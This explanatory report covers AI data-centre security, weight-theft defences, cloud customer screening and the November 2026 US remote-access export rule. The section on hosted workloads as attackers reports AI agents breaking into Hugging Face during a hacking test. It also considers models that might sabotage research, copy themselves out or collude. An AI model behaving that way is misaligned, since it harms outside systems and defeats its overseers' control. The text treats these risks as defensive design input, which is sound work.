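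They also depend on a few manufacturers. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relies on protected hardware in the server's ordinary processor, and commercial chip makers don't claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) adds that buyers have little bargaining power because AI hardware has so few suppliers.

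### Administrator access

An attacker with an administrator's password may not need to break any other defence. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends treating the network connecting the BMCs and other management tools as one of the most sensitive parts of the site, because an intruder there could take over a whole cluster.

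For the most dangerous actions, Thiergart and colleagues want dual authorization, under which two people must approve a command before it runs. This guards against one dishonest employee or one stolen password, but not against two people working together. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

Requiring a second approval causes delays, particularly at night or during an emergency. If 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour stand idle for two hours until a second approver answers the phone, the operator loses $40,000. Operators will be tempted to create an emergency account that skips the second approval, and an attacker would look for that account.

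### Separating customers who share chips

Cloud providers often put several customers on the same server, and sometimes on the same chip, to keep expensive hardware busy. Software normally keeps them apart by giving each customer a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. A malicious customer may try to break out of their virtual machine and access the underlying server or another customer's memory.

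Some attacks don't require a breakout. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a provider fails to clear a chip's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read the leftover data, which could include model weights. They also cite research on Rowhammer attacks, in which a program reads the same memory cells so rapidly that nearby bits change. On a GPU, researchers used this method to make a model much less accurate.

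Renting out whole servers reduces the risk from other customers on the same machine, but a customer with full control of a server may be able to plant malicious firmware that is still there when the next customer arrives. The provider therefore has to check and restore the firmware between rentals, as well as clear the memory.

Firewalls are of limited use inside a training cluster because they inspect traffic entering and leaving a site, whereas most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips. The links between chips often let one machine read or write another's memory directly, and the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that ordinary monitoring could keep up with their speed. It also notes that accelerator networks lack points where an operator could inspect the traffic.

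Strictly separating customers wastes capacity. If a provider gives every customer whole servers with eight chips each, a customer that needs three chips leaves five idle. That waste is reasonable for a company with valuable model weights, but hard to justify for a student who wants to run an open model.

### Storing and exporting weights

Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk unless the thief also has the key. But the chips need unencrypted weights to compute, so an attacker inside the running system may be able to bypass the encryption. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave.

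Limiting outgoing bandwidth makes model weights harder to steal because the files are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation. A thief could copy a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At one megabit per second, the theft would take 93 days, which would give the operator much more time to notice. The slower connection could still carry about 20,000 words of plain text a second, so a model could go on answering questions.

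Training across several sites would suffer much more, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might carry encrypted disks between sites once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that multi-site training may be infeasible.

An export limit also does not protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can give away an important technique in a short conversation. The limit does not stop a customer from distilling a model by asking it many questions, either.

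Developers create extra copies of the weights during training by regularly saving checkpoints, which are snapshots that let them resume after a failure. A run that saves one every three hours produces 240 in 30 days. Each contains a usable version of the model, so the developer has to either protect it as carefully as the final model or delete it.

### Security logs

Logs can expose a theft in progress and help investigators afterwards, although they can't prevent one. They are particularly useful against insiders, whose individual actions may look legitimate. A skilled intruder will try to delete the logs, so the operator should immediately send them to a separate system that the site's administrators can't alter.

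Logging uses storage and staff time, and the logs can themselves be sensitive. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording users' questions and the model's answers to detect people trying to imitate the model. Those records may contain a customer's business plans or medical details, which a thief could steal if the logs are poorly protected.

### What ETSI TS 104 033 requires

ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned many of these measures into a specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026). It is written for people who design AI computing platforms, and it applies both to platforms in data centres and to smaller ones close to users. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) called the specification a baseline for systems that train and run AI models.

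ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A platform shall:

- use secure boot, and have external debugging ports disabled after manufacture;
- prohibit remote access to root accounts, which have unlimited control over a system;
- keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit;
- keep each customer's content and allocated chip resources from other customers;
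- record events that involve models and other AI assets, and protect the logs from unauthorised access;
- be able to resume training after a fault or an attack.

ETSI recommends, but does not require, several measures that would matter against a determined thief. They include separating customers with hardware rather than software, letting customers hold their own encryption keys, preventing anyone from changing log entries once recorded, and detecting intrusions. A platform could therefore comply while its provider holds every customer's keys and its administrators can rewrite the logs.

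ETSI's TS 104 033 does not require a two-person rule or staff vetting. It also sets a single baseline rather than separate levels for different attackers. It uses the unchanged threat analysis from ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), which predates most of the current concern about AI agents. TS 104 033 is a useful minimum for a cloud platform, but meeting it would not show that a provider had reached SL3, which requires protection against insiders.

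### How the general standards compare

Most providers already follow broader security standards. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, requires a company to identify its security risks, choose controls and review whether they work. FedRAMP assesses cloud services against controls from SP 800-53. The AI Controls Matrix, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, adapts cloud security controls to AI.

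| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out for AI chips and weights |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A company's management of security risks, including staff and suppliers | Specific rules for weights, checkpoints and networks between AI chips; the company selects controls to fit its own risk assessment |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Technical, physical and staff controls, including dual authorization | AI-specific assets and attacks; organisations must decide many of the details |
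| FedRAMP | Cloud services that US agencies use, assessed with controls from SP 800-53 | Largely the same AI-specific gaps; private training sites fall outside the programme |
| AI Controls Matrix | AI services in the cloud, including the security of models | Ways to inspect traffic between chips; detailed protection against state eavesdroppers |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Start-up, encryption, customer separation, logs and recovery on AI platforms | Staff vetting, two-person approval, secure buildings and levels of attacker |
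| SL5 draft | Buildings, staff, hardware, suppliers and the export of weights | Measures with short lead times; ordinary public cloud services |

The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the general standards work well for the systems they were designed for, which do not include AI training. Its analysis covers sites with a single owner and a single user, so it probably understates the difficulties of a shared cloud. The Foundation recommends starting with the strictest set of SP 800-53 controls and adding an overlay for AI, as the SL5 Task Force has done.

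An overlay can specify details that SP 800-53 leaves open. For example, the standard's dual authorization control requires each organisation to choose which commands need two approvals, so a company could comply by choosing only the deletion of old backups. The SL5 draft directs organisations to focus on operations involving the protected models and their keys, and requires one approver of any operation on weights to have the highest clearance.

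### Dividing the work between provider and customer

Cloud companies split security duties with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. When a customer rents raw computing capacity, the provider normally secures the building, the physical machines and the software that separates customers, while the customer secures its own programs, accounts and data. Even if the provider does its part perfectly, the customer's model weights can be stolen if the customer makes its storage folder public or lets a former employee keep a password.

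A customer usually can't inspect the baseboard management controller (BMC), the firmware or the provider's administrator accounts, so security failures there are hard for it to detect. Any of these failures could expose the customer's model weights. To judge whether the weights are safe, the customer has to rely on the provider's promises, on audit reports or on attestation.

The two companies can also leave a task undone because each expects the other to do it. A provider may offer encryption that the customer has to switch on. The provider may clear a chip's memory when a rental ends but not between jobs within the same rental, which matters if the customer is a reseller that runs jobs for several clients. Detection has a similar gap because the provider sees a large transfer leaving the site but doesn't know whether it contains weights, while the customer would recognise the file but may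 not be monitoring the connection.

Guo and Tomlinson describe another conflict, which arises when one company owns a model, another uses it and a third runs the data centre. The user wants its data kept private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator needs to know that neither is running malicious code. Inspecting a workload thoroughly may reassure the operator, but it also gives the operator's staff a chance to see the data or the weights.

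A contract can close many of these gaps by naming one party for each task. It should specify who holds the keys, who deletes old checkpoints, who clears the chips, and who must report a suspected theft and within how many hours. Resellers need to pass the same duties on to their own clients.

### Worked example: no single administrator can copy the weights

A rule against administrators copying model weights is too vague to test unless it defines its terms. "Administrator" has to include the cloud provider's staff as well as the developer's, and "weights" has to include checkpoints and backups. "Copy" should mean obtaining any readable part of the model outside the approved machines, since a thief could remove a large file in pieces.

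The developer then needs technical settings that enforce the rule:

1. It encrypts every copy of the weights and divides the master key among five custodians, any two of whom can rebuild it. One way is to hide the key as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and give each custodian a different point on the line. Two points fix the line and reveal the key, while one point reveals nothing about it.
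2. It lets approved machines obtain a working key automatically when they restart, but only if they prove that they are running approved software. Otherwise two custodians would have to attend every restart.
3. It blocks remote root access and removes tools that let an administrator type commands on machines holding readable weights. New software needs two signatures before it can run there.
4. It limits the speed of outgoing connections and sends logs to a system run by another team.

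The approval system itself needs the same protection. If one administrator can reset a colleague's password, the administrator can make a request and then approve it in the colleague's name. Adding a custodian, changing the list of approved software and switching off the logs must therefore also require two people.

Staff also need procedures. Anyone requesting an export gives a written reason, and an approver from a different team checks the destination and file size. The security team withdraws a person's access on the day they leave, and two people witness the destruction of old disks. For emergencies, the developer keeps a rota of custodians instead of an account that bypasses the rule.

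The developer can test these protections on a dummy model that is the same size as the real one and protected in the same way. It gives a tester the full access of one real administrator for a week. The tester tries to approve their own request, reset a colleague's password, restore a backup to an unprotected machine, install a program that sends the weights out, and read memory through the BMC. The system fails the test if the tester obtains even one readable block of the dummy model, or if any attempt is missing from the logs. The developer repeats the test for every administrator role, including those at the cloud provider.

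Two custodians should also carry out a legitimate export during the same week. If they can't, the tester's failure may show only that the export system was broken. If the tester gets through by resetting a password, the developer would have to put password resets under dual authorization and run the whole test again, because a fix in one place can open a gap in another.

Passing this test does not rule out collusion or an unknown flaw in the chips. A platform that meets every requirement of TS 104 033 could still fail it, because an on-site administrator might be able to copy the weights without help.

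### When the hosted workload is the attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cloud security usually assumes that an attacker is an outsider, a dishonest employee or a malicious customer. In this case the customer was OpenAI, a well-known company, so checking its identity would not have prevented the attack.

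NIST's draft of the same month already lists agents among insider threats, because they act on their own with access they have been given. Thiergart and colleagues also consider models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of a site. They argue that many of the defences against spies would help, but their first version contains no measures specific to such models.

Providers therefore have to protect workloads from outsiders and also prevent workloads from harming outside systems. Slowing the outgoing connection is not enough, because an agent can attack another company with a few short commands. A safer default is to block all outside connections except those on an approved list, give each agent its own temporary password, and prevent agents from accessing the controls used to stop them. A second agent's approval should not count under a two-person rule, since both agents might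 make the same mistake or collude.

These limits make agents less useful, because many tasks require them to search the web or use other companies' services. But the provider can apply the limits even when confidential computing hides the customer's code and data, because it can still control where the traffic goes.

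## Checking a customer before granting access

A provider with well-guarded machines still has to decide who can use them. Most proposals rely on the know-your-customer (KYC) screening that banks use. The provider has the most leverage before granting access, because the applicant hasn't yet received what they want. It also knows the least about the applicant at that point, since a new customer has no record of use to examine.

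### From application to decision

The provider first decides which applicants to screen, and how thoroughly. It could check everyone who opens an account, only foreigners, or only those who want a lot of compute. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all customers and a full investigation of the few who could train a leading model. The order book is strong evidence of who those few are, because it shows how many chips each account has booked and for how long, but it can miss a large customer who uses ten small accounts. The provider can't put much weight on an applicant's promise that a project will stay small.

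The provider next collects identity details. For a company, Egan and Heim list the registered name and office, proof of incorporation, legal form, directors, senior managers and a tax number. For the people who own or run it, they list full names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity document number. These details are useful mainly because the provider can look them up. Email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses are less useful, because email addresses are free, phone numbers are cheap, and anyone can hide an internet address by connecting through a machine in another country.

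The provider checks the applicant's details against a source that the applicant does not control. An entry that the provider downloads from a company register is better evidence than a scanned certificate, which the applicant may have edited. But the entry proves only that the company exists, not that it does any business. A transfer from a bank account in the company's name is some further evidence, since the bank should also have identified the account holder. A card payment adds little, because the card may be stolen.

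The provider then looks for the beneficial owners. US banking rules define them as people who exercise substantial control over a company or own at least 25% of it. The ownership threshold is easy to avoid, since five partners with 20% each all fall below it. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer has an economic share of only 24% (0.6 × 0.4), yet may direct the largest block of votes. The control test is meant to catch such people, but it depends on facts that seldom appear in a company register, such as who lent the money or who chooses the directors. Audited accounts for every company in the chain are good evidence of ownership, and much stronger than a signed ownership chart, which proves very little.

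Once it has the names, the provider checks them against government lists. In the United States these include the Treasury's list of people and companies whose assets it has blocked, and the BIS Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. A name match backed by the same birth date or registration number is strong evidence that the customer is the listed party. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the customer has no link to a listed party, because a listed group can set up a new company, and a Chinese or Russian name can have several English spellings.

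Before approving a listed company's subsidiary, a provider must also check whether the rule that applies export restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies is in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended the rule in November 2025, and the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it.

The applicant also has to explain what it wants the compute for. The provider can hardly verify the answer directly, particularly if it offers confidential computing, but it can compare the answer with the order. Training a large model takes many chips with fast links between them, while a finished model can often serve users from smaller, separate groups of chips. A company that says it runs a customer-service chatbot but orders 4,000 closely linked chips therefore has to explain why it needs them.

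All this information helps determine the customer's risk tier. Egan and Heim propose that the government define a high-risk profile, which might include a place on a sanctions list, owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. Some of these signs are much weaker than others. For example, their list includes a senior manager currently holding a post at a research institution in a country of concern, which would apply to many honest scientists.

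Finally, the provider approves the customer, approves it with limits, refuses it or reports it to the government. Limits could include fewer chips, a shorter contract or a ban on resale. The salesperson should not make this decision, because they may earn a commission on the deal. Applicants who fail need a way to appeal, since a real company may fail because thieves used its name to open an account.

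### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim designed their 2023 scheme for a handful of very large customers. Its threshold is based on the total number of operations a customer uses, which a provider can calculate from the chip type and the hours billed. They suggested starting at the level of the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and a customer who could spend that much could also afford the cost of the paperwork.

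A provider may not know in advance how much compute a customer will use. Egan and Heim therefore propose warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the customer can complete the checks before reaching it. A customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a leading developer or about as much. However, developers run many experiments before the final training run, so their total use may be two to four times what that run takes. An account's total use could therefore reach the threshold even if no single model did.

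Two months later, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, the same researchers supported a higher starting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4 (Heim and Egan, 2023). They chose it because it excluded the models that existed then but would cover the next generation. Efficiency gains put any fixed number out of date, so they want the government to review the threshold regularly, and they accept that it could go up if society became better at handling the risks.

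Above the threshold, providers would identify the customer and its owners, keep records, watch for changes in use, and report customers who fit the high-risk profile. They would not inspect code or data. They would also have to detect one customer posing as several, and share information to catch customers who split their work among several providers. US competition law may restrict such sharing. One possible method is private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find which names appear on both their customer lists without revealing the others.

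The government would have equally extensive duties. Egan and Heim want a new unit in the Commerce Department to set the rules, spot-check companies, impose substantial penalties and perhaps reward whistleblowers. They also want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and names countries that fail to apply them.

The scheme was milder towards China than the rule BIS adopted in November 2026. Heim and Egan advised against restricting whole countries and wanted to stop large-scale access only for organisations on the Entity List. They argued that because remote access is easy to withdraw, the government could wait until it saw a serious risk. To help it notice one, they suggested that providers report every six months how much compute they were supplying to each region, including to customers below the threshold. This approach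 depends on officials recognising a dangerous model quickly, and the customer may have downloaded the model's weights before they do.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The most detailed government plan so far, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covered a much wider group of customers. It proposed that every US company renting out raw computing capacity (IaaS) run a customer identification programme, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers for attacks, abandoning them and moving on to new ones. The plan therefore covered ordinary servers and even free trials, not only AI chips.

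Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would have verified foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. Each provider could have chosen its own methods, but its programme would have had to state what it would do when verification failed. Once a year, the provider would have certified that the programme was up to date and reported how often it had been unable to identify a foreign customer.

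American customers would not have gone through verification. A provider would have had to tell Americans from foreigners using unverified details, so a hacker with a convincing American name and address might have avoided verification. The Bureau of Industry and Security saw this problem and asked the public whether the details would be enough. It also excluded foreign subsidiaries of US providers from the definition of a US provider, which left a gap for compute rented through them.

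Foreign resellers would have needed programmes of the same standard. If a US provider received evidence that a reseller had no such programme or did not follow it, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The Commerce Secretary could also have ordered providers to close accounts, or set conditions on them, for particular foreigners or whole countries linked to hacking.

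The AI-specific part required a provider to report when it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a large model with abilities useful for cyber attacks. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) lists what the reports would have contained: the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, facts about the model, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches. A provider can measure the compute itself, but it would have had to rely on the customer's word about the model and the breaches.

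According to Allison and Triolo, officials hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but the department had not issued a final version when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day, he revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the basis for the proposal's requirements on AI training reports and foreign resellers. He did not at the same time revoke the proposal's other basis, Executive Order 13984, which he had signed in January 2021, so it could still support identity checks by US providers. No final rule seems to have followed, so the January 2024 proposal is not binding.

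### Red flags and present practice

BIS relied instead on export law, under which a supplier that ignores a red flag risks being treated as if it knew of the violation. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it published guidance on signs that a buyer might divert advanced chips. The signs include a customer founded after October 2022, when the main US chip controls began, and a customer that will not say who will use the chips or for what. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run them. BIS also advised exporters to find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

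In a companion statement on cloud customers, BIS warned that a supplier may need a licence to sell chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train models for a company from China or another restricted country, and that the models are for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers could rarely know that much about their customers' customers, which is partly why BIS replaced this test with a limit on computing power in November 2026.

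A data centre's infrastructure is probably the most useful of these signs, because an applicant can't fake a power supply with paperwork. On the figures given earlier, 2,000 H100s draw more than 2.5 megawatts before cooling, so a site with a one-megawatt connection cannot be their real destination. The founding date is a much weaker sign, because many honest AI companies also started after October 2022.

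Providers' routine checks have been lighter. When the Commerce Department asked about them in 2021, commenters said that providers collected no uniform set of data but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. But Egan and Heim note that customers who spend tens of millions of dollars usually have to negotiate with a sales team, and that the provider may already investigate them to make sure it gets paid. A well-funded front company for a foreign state could pass such a check.

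Among the large providers, Microsoft has gone furthest in public by calling for know-your-customer (KYC) rules for advanced AI. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have made voluntary promises about AI safety, but those promises do not include tracing a customer's owners. The practices described in 2021 and 2023 may have changed, because the November 2026 rule gives any provider with data centres abroad a strong reason to ask about ownership.

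### Worked example: a new company in Singapore

Suppose a six-month-old company in Singapore asks an American cloud provider to rent it 2,000 H100s in a data centre in Japan for six months. At $2 per chip-hour, the order is worth about $17.5 million.

The provider first works out whether the order is large enough for a full check. The chips have an aggregate TPP of 31.7 million. This is far above the limit for restricted-country companies of 12 million, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA, so the outcome depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is located. A threshold based on total operations would give a different answer. Running at 30% of their peak speed for six months, the chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the estimate for GPT-4. Under Egan and Heim's original threshold, the rental would end before the first warning, at 50% of that threshold.

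The provider downloads the company's entry from the Singapore register. The entry confirms the name, the date of registration and two directors. One director is a professional who sits on many boards. This is not suspicious in itself, because Singapore requires every company to have a local resident as a director, and foreign founders often hire one.

Ownership is harder to establish. The applicant's only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands, and the applicant supplies a chart naming a Singaporean engineer as that company's sole owner. The provider has no independent evidence for the chart, so it asks where the $17.5 million will come from. The applicant sends a bank letter showing a loan from a firm in Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China. None of the names appears on a government list, but that means little for a company this young.

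The applicant says it will train a language model for banks in South-East Asia. A cluster of 2,000 chips suits that purpose, but the company has three employees, and none of them has trained a large model before. The provider puts the application in the highest risk tier. It does not refuse yet, because many real start-ups are also young, small and foreign-funded.

Instead, it asks for the lender's accounts, the loan agreement and a letter from one of the banks, which it confirms by calling the bank on a publicly listed number. Its decision depends on what comes back:

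- If the loan agreement gives a Chinese parent company control of the applicant, the provider refuses the order unless BIS grants a licence.
- If the applicant won't supply the documents, the provider refuses. It also considers a report to BIS, since silence about ownership is itself a red flag.
- If the documents show that the engineer controls the company and the lender is an ordinary investor, the provider approves 500 chips for the first two months and bans resale. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of 7.9 million, so if the provider has misjudged the parent, the supply will at least have stayed below the limit.

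If the company wanted to buy the chips and install them in Singapore, the exporter would also need a licence, however good the company's answers were.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate check flags mostly honest applicants when bad ones are rare. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 companies apply to a provider, and 20 of them are fronts for a prohibited buyer. The check catches 18 of the fronts (90%) and misses two. It also wrongly flags about 200 of the 9,980 honest companies (2%), so only about one in 12 flagged companies is a front.

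The sensible response to a flag is to investigate the customer further. Refusing everyone flagged would turn away 11 honest customers for each front, and ignoring the flags would admit all the fronts. At ten hours per case, the 218 investigations would take one employee a little over a year.

Screening only large orders improves the odds. Suppose that 500 of the applicants want large clusters, and that ten of the 20 fronts are among them:

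| | All applicants | Large orders only |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants checked | 10,000 | 500 |
| Fronts caught | 18 | 9 |
| Honest applicants flagged | About 200 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 48% |
| Fronts admitted | 2 | 11 |

The provider now has 19 cases to investigate instead of 218, and about half of the 19 are fronts. But it also admits the ten fronts that placed small orders and one that placed a large order and passed the check. This is worthwhile if small orders do little harm, as Egan and Heim assume for the training of frontier models, but not if the fronts can combine their small orders.

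A second check on the flagged applicants would help only if it used different evidence, because a forged ownership chart that fools one reviewer will probably fool the next. Real front companies also study the rules, so the two that get through are likely to be the best funded and best prepared.

### Privacy

Industry groups objected to the 2024 proposal partly on privacy grounds. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about harm to companies and to internet users who value the security of sensitive information. The proposal defined IaaS broadly enough to cover proxy services, which some people use to protect their privacy. Files of names, home addresses and payment details would also attract thieves.

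Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans raised concerns about privacy and trade secrets. They suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. US cloud companies would then only confirm that a customer had notified its government.

Defenders of screening reply that a provider can identify a customer without reading its data, and that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone. This is a good defence of Egan and Heim's scheme, which would collect personal details from the owners and managers of a few large companies, but not of the 2024 proposal, which had no minimum size for identity checks.

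### Cost to small providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many resellers of computing capacity there were, and its estimates ran from zero to 1,812. It assumed that an employee would need 20 minutes to identify a customer and record the result, at a cost of $39. Twenty minutes may be enough to check a company with one shareholder and a clear register entry, but not the Singapore company.

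Fixed costs would burden small companies most. On the lowest estimates, a reseller with 100 new foreign accounts a year would spend about $21,700 in its first year, or $217 per account. That total includes $9,440 to write a programme and $4,872 to update it. A reseller with 1,000 new accounts would spend about $57 per account.

BIS considered exempting small companies but decided that attackers would go to them. Instead, it would let a US reseller adopt the customer-screening programme of the provider it buys from, which would remove much of the cost of writing one. Requiring checks only for customers above a compute threshold would help more, since a reseller with only 50 chips could not serve such a customer. A small provider with 2,000 chips has a weaker case for relief, because one malicious customer could rent them all.

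### Customers moving abroad

Heim and Egan warn that if the United States adopts strict rules alone, customers may choose providers in less regulated countries, and global cloud companies may move business to foreign entities. The United States would then lose both the sales and the ability to see what those customers were doing. In 2024, according to Allison and Triolo, three American companies had about two-thirds of the world market for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), but Huawei and Alibaba were competing with them in some regions.

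One response is to tie customer screening to a provider's chips instead of its nationality. The November 2026 rule does this, so a customer that leaves an American provider for a Malaysian one with Nvidia chips still faces questions about its parent company. This closes the easiest way to avoid screening for as long as customers prefer American chips. The rule doesn't cover providers that use Chinese chips, and every new condition makes those chips somewhat more attractive.

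### What banking shows

Banks have spent heavily on checks like these for decades. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States, and $274.1 billion worldwide, on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, so it may be too high.

From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller sums, a practice called structuring. Shell companies also continued to hide their owners. This history is good evidence that penalties make companies file reports, but the rise in reports doesn't show that money laundering fell.

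Compute providers have some advantages over banks in screening customers. Far fewer customers want thousands of chips than want to move $10,000, so a government could investigate each of them. Splitting a large training run between providers is also harder than splitting a sum of money. Those advantages disappear for work that divides easily, such as answering users' questions with a finished model or training many small ones.

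Shell companies remain as much of a problem for compute as for banking. Egan and Heim hoped that a US duty to report beneficial owners, which took effect in January 2024, would make it easier to identify who is behind them. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a foreign buyer can still set up an American company without telling the Treasury who owns it. A cloud provider that wants to know has to find out for itself.

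## Tracing the real user and counting the compute: the US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, restricted-country companies, such as Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, could use a data centre in a third country to rent chips they could not lawfully buy. Even a provider that checked its customers carefully could supply these companies with huge amounts of computing.

The November 2026 remote-access rule is BIS's attempt to close this gap. It also introduced the licences for Malaysia and four other countries and rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The most important part for renting is a new section of the US export regulations, 744.24, which requires chip suppliers to find out who will actually use the machines in a foreign data centre and how much computing those users will get.

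### How overseas rental grew

According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that a company providing computing capacity through the cloud was not exporting anything. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that the provider does not send the user "any commodity, software, or technology". The chip stays in its rack while the customer sends in code and data and receives results.

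This advice became much more important after October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of AI chips to China. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were then regularly named among the ten largest importers of AI chips, though their economies are much smaller than that rank suggests. Smugglers probably took some of the chips to China, but renting them out was easier and looked lawful.

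BIS began cautiously, with a May 2025 warning to suppliers that covered only models for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also told foreign companies that it might put them on the Entity List if they trained such models for companies from restricted countries. This guidance posed little risk to a Chinese company training a shopping assistant in Malaysia.

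In the preamble to the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that large amounts of rented compute are dangerous in themselves. A company can use them to train and run models that help develop weapons, spy on computer networks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. A company that needs a licence to own a cluster should not be able to get the same computing power by renting one.

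### The questions a supplier has to answer

A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 if the answer to all five of these questions is yes:

1. Are the goods covered? Section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.
2. Are they going to a data centre outside the United States? Every foreign country counts, including close allies.
3. Does the data centre provide access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or will it do so, either alone or together with sites linked to it?
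4. Is that access "to or for" a restricted-country company? Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries besides Macau, from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe.
5. Does the supplier know this at the time of the transaction? In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

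The usual licence exceptions do not apply, and BIS reviews each application on its merits. BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a licence for particular goods and recipients.

A foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts, such as chips, normally falls outside the US export rules. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies can't rely on this allowance if they know, at any point in the supply chain, that the product will end up in a prohibited use.

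WilmerHale finds no exception in the data-centre control for American cloud companies either. Such a company can receive chips in Malaysia without a country licence, but it needs a licence if it rents too many of them to a Chinese company.

National Law Review notes that section 744.24 by its terms does not cover compute that a Chinese company rents inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. This leaves an odd gap, since a Chinese company could rent 2,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the control, but not in Japan. There may be a good reason for the difference, since American officials can inspect and shut down a site in Texas far more easily, but a model trained there would be just as capable.

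### How many chips stay below the threshold

BIS gives the limit in TPP and leaves suppliers to work out how many chips that is. The rounded H100 figure used so far, 15,840 TPP, is not precise enough near the limit. Two more exact figures are in use, and they give different answers. Multiplying the chip's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second by 16 gives 15,824 TPP. Multiplying its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion by 8 gives 15,832 TPP, the figure National Law Review uses.

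| Number of H100s | At 15,824 TPP each | At 15,832 TPP each |
|---|---|---|
| 757 | 11,978,768 | 11,984,824 |
| 758 | 11,994,592 | 12,000,656 |
| 759 | 12,010,416 | 12,016,488 |

A data centre can provide 758 H100s and stay below the limit at the lower figure, but at the higher one the 758th chip takes the total 656 TPP over. A careful provider would stop at 757. If it rents out whole servers of eight chips, the choice of figure doesn't matter, because 94 servers stay below the limit and 95 exceed it either way.

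Newer chips are faster, so the limit allows fewer of them. National Law Review estimates 36,000 TPP for Nvidia's B200 and 54,000 for its B300. At those figures, the limit allows 333 B200s or 222 B300s, and either group totals 11,988,000 TPP. A provider that rents out only complete GB300 racks, with 72 B300-class chips per rack, can supply at most three (11,664,000 TPP).

The limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer obtain each year without a licence. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Based on the power figures given earlier, 757 H100s draw a little under one megawatt before cooling.

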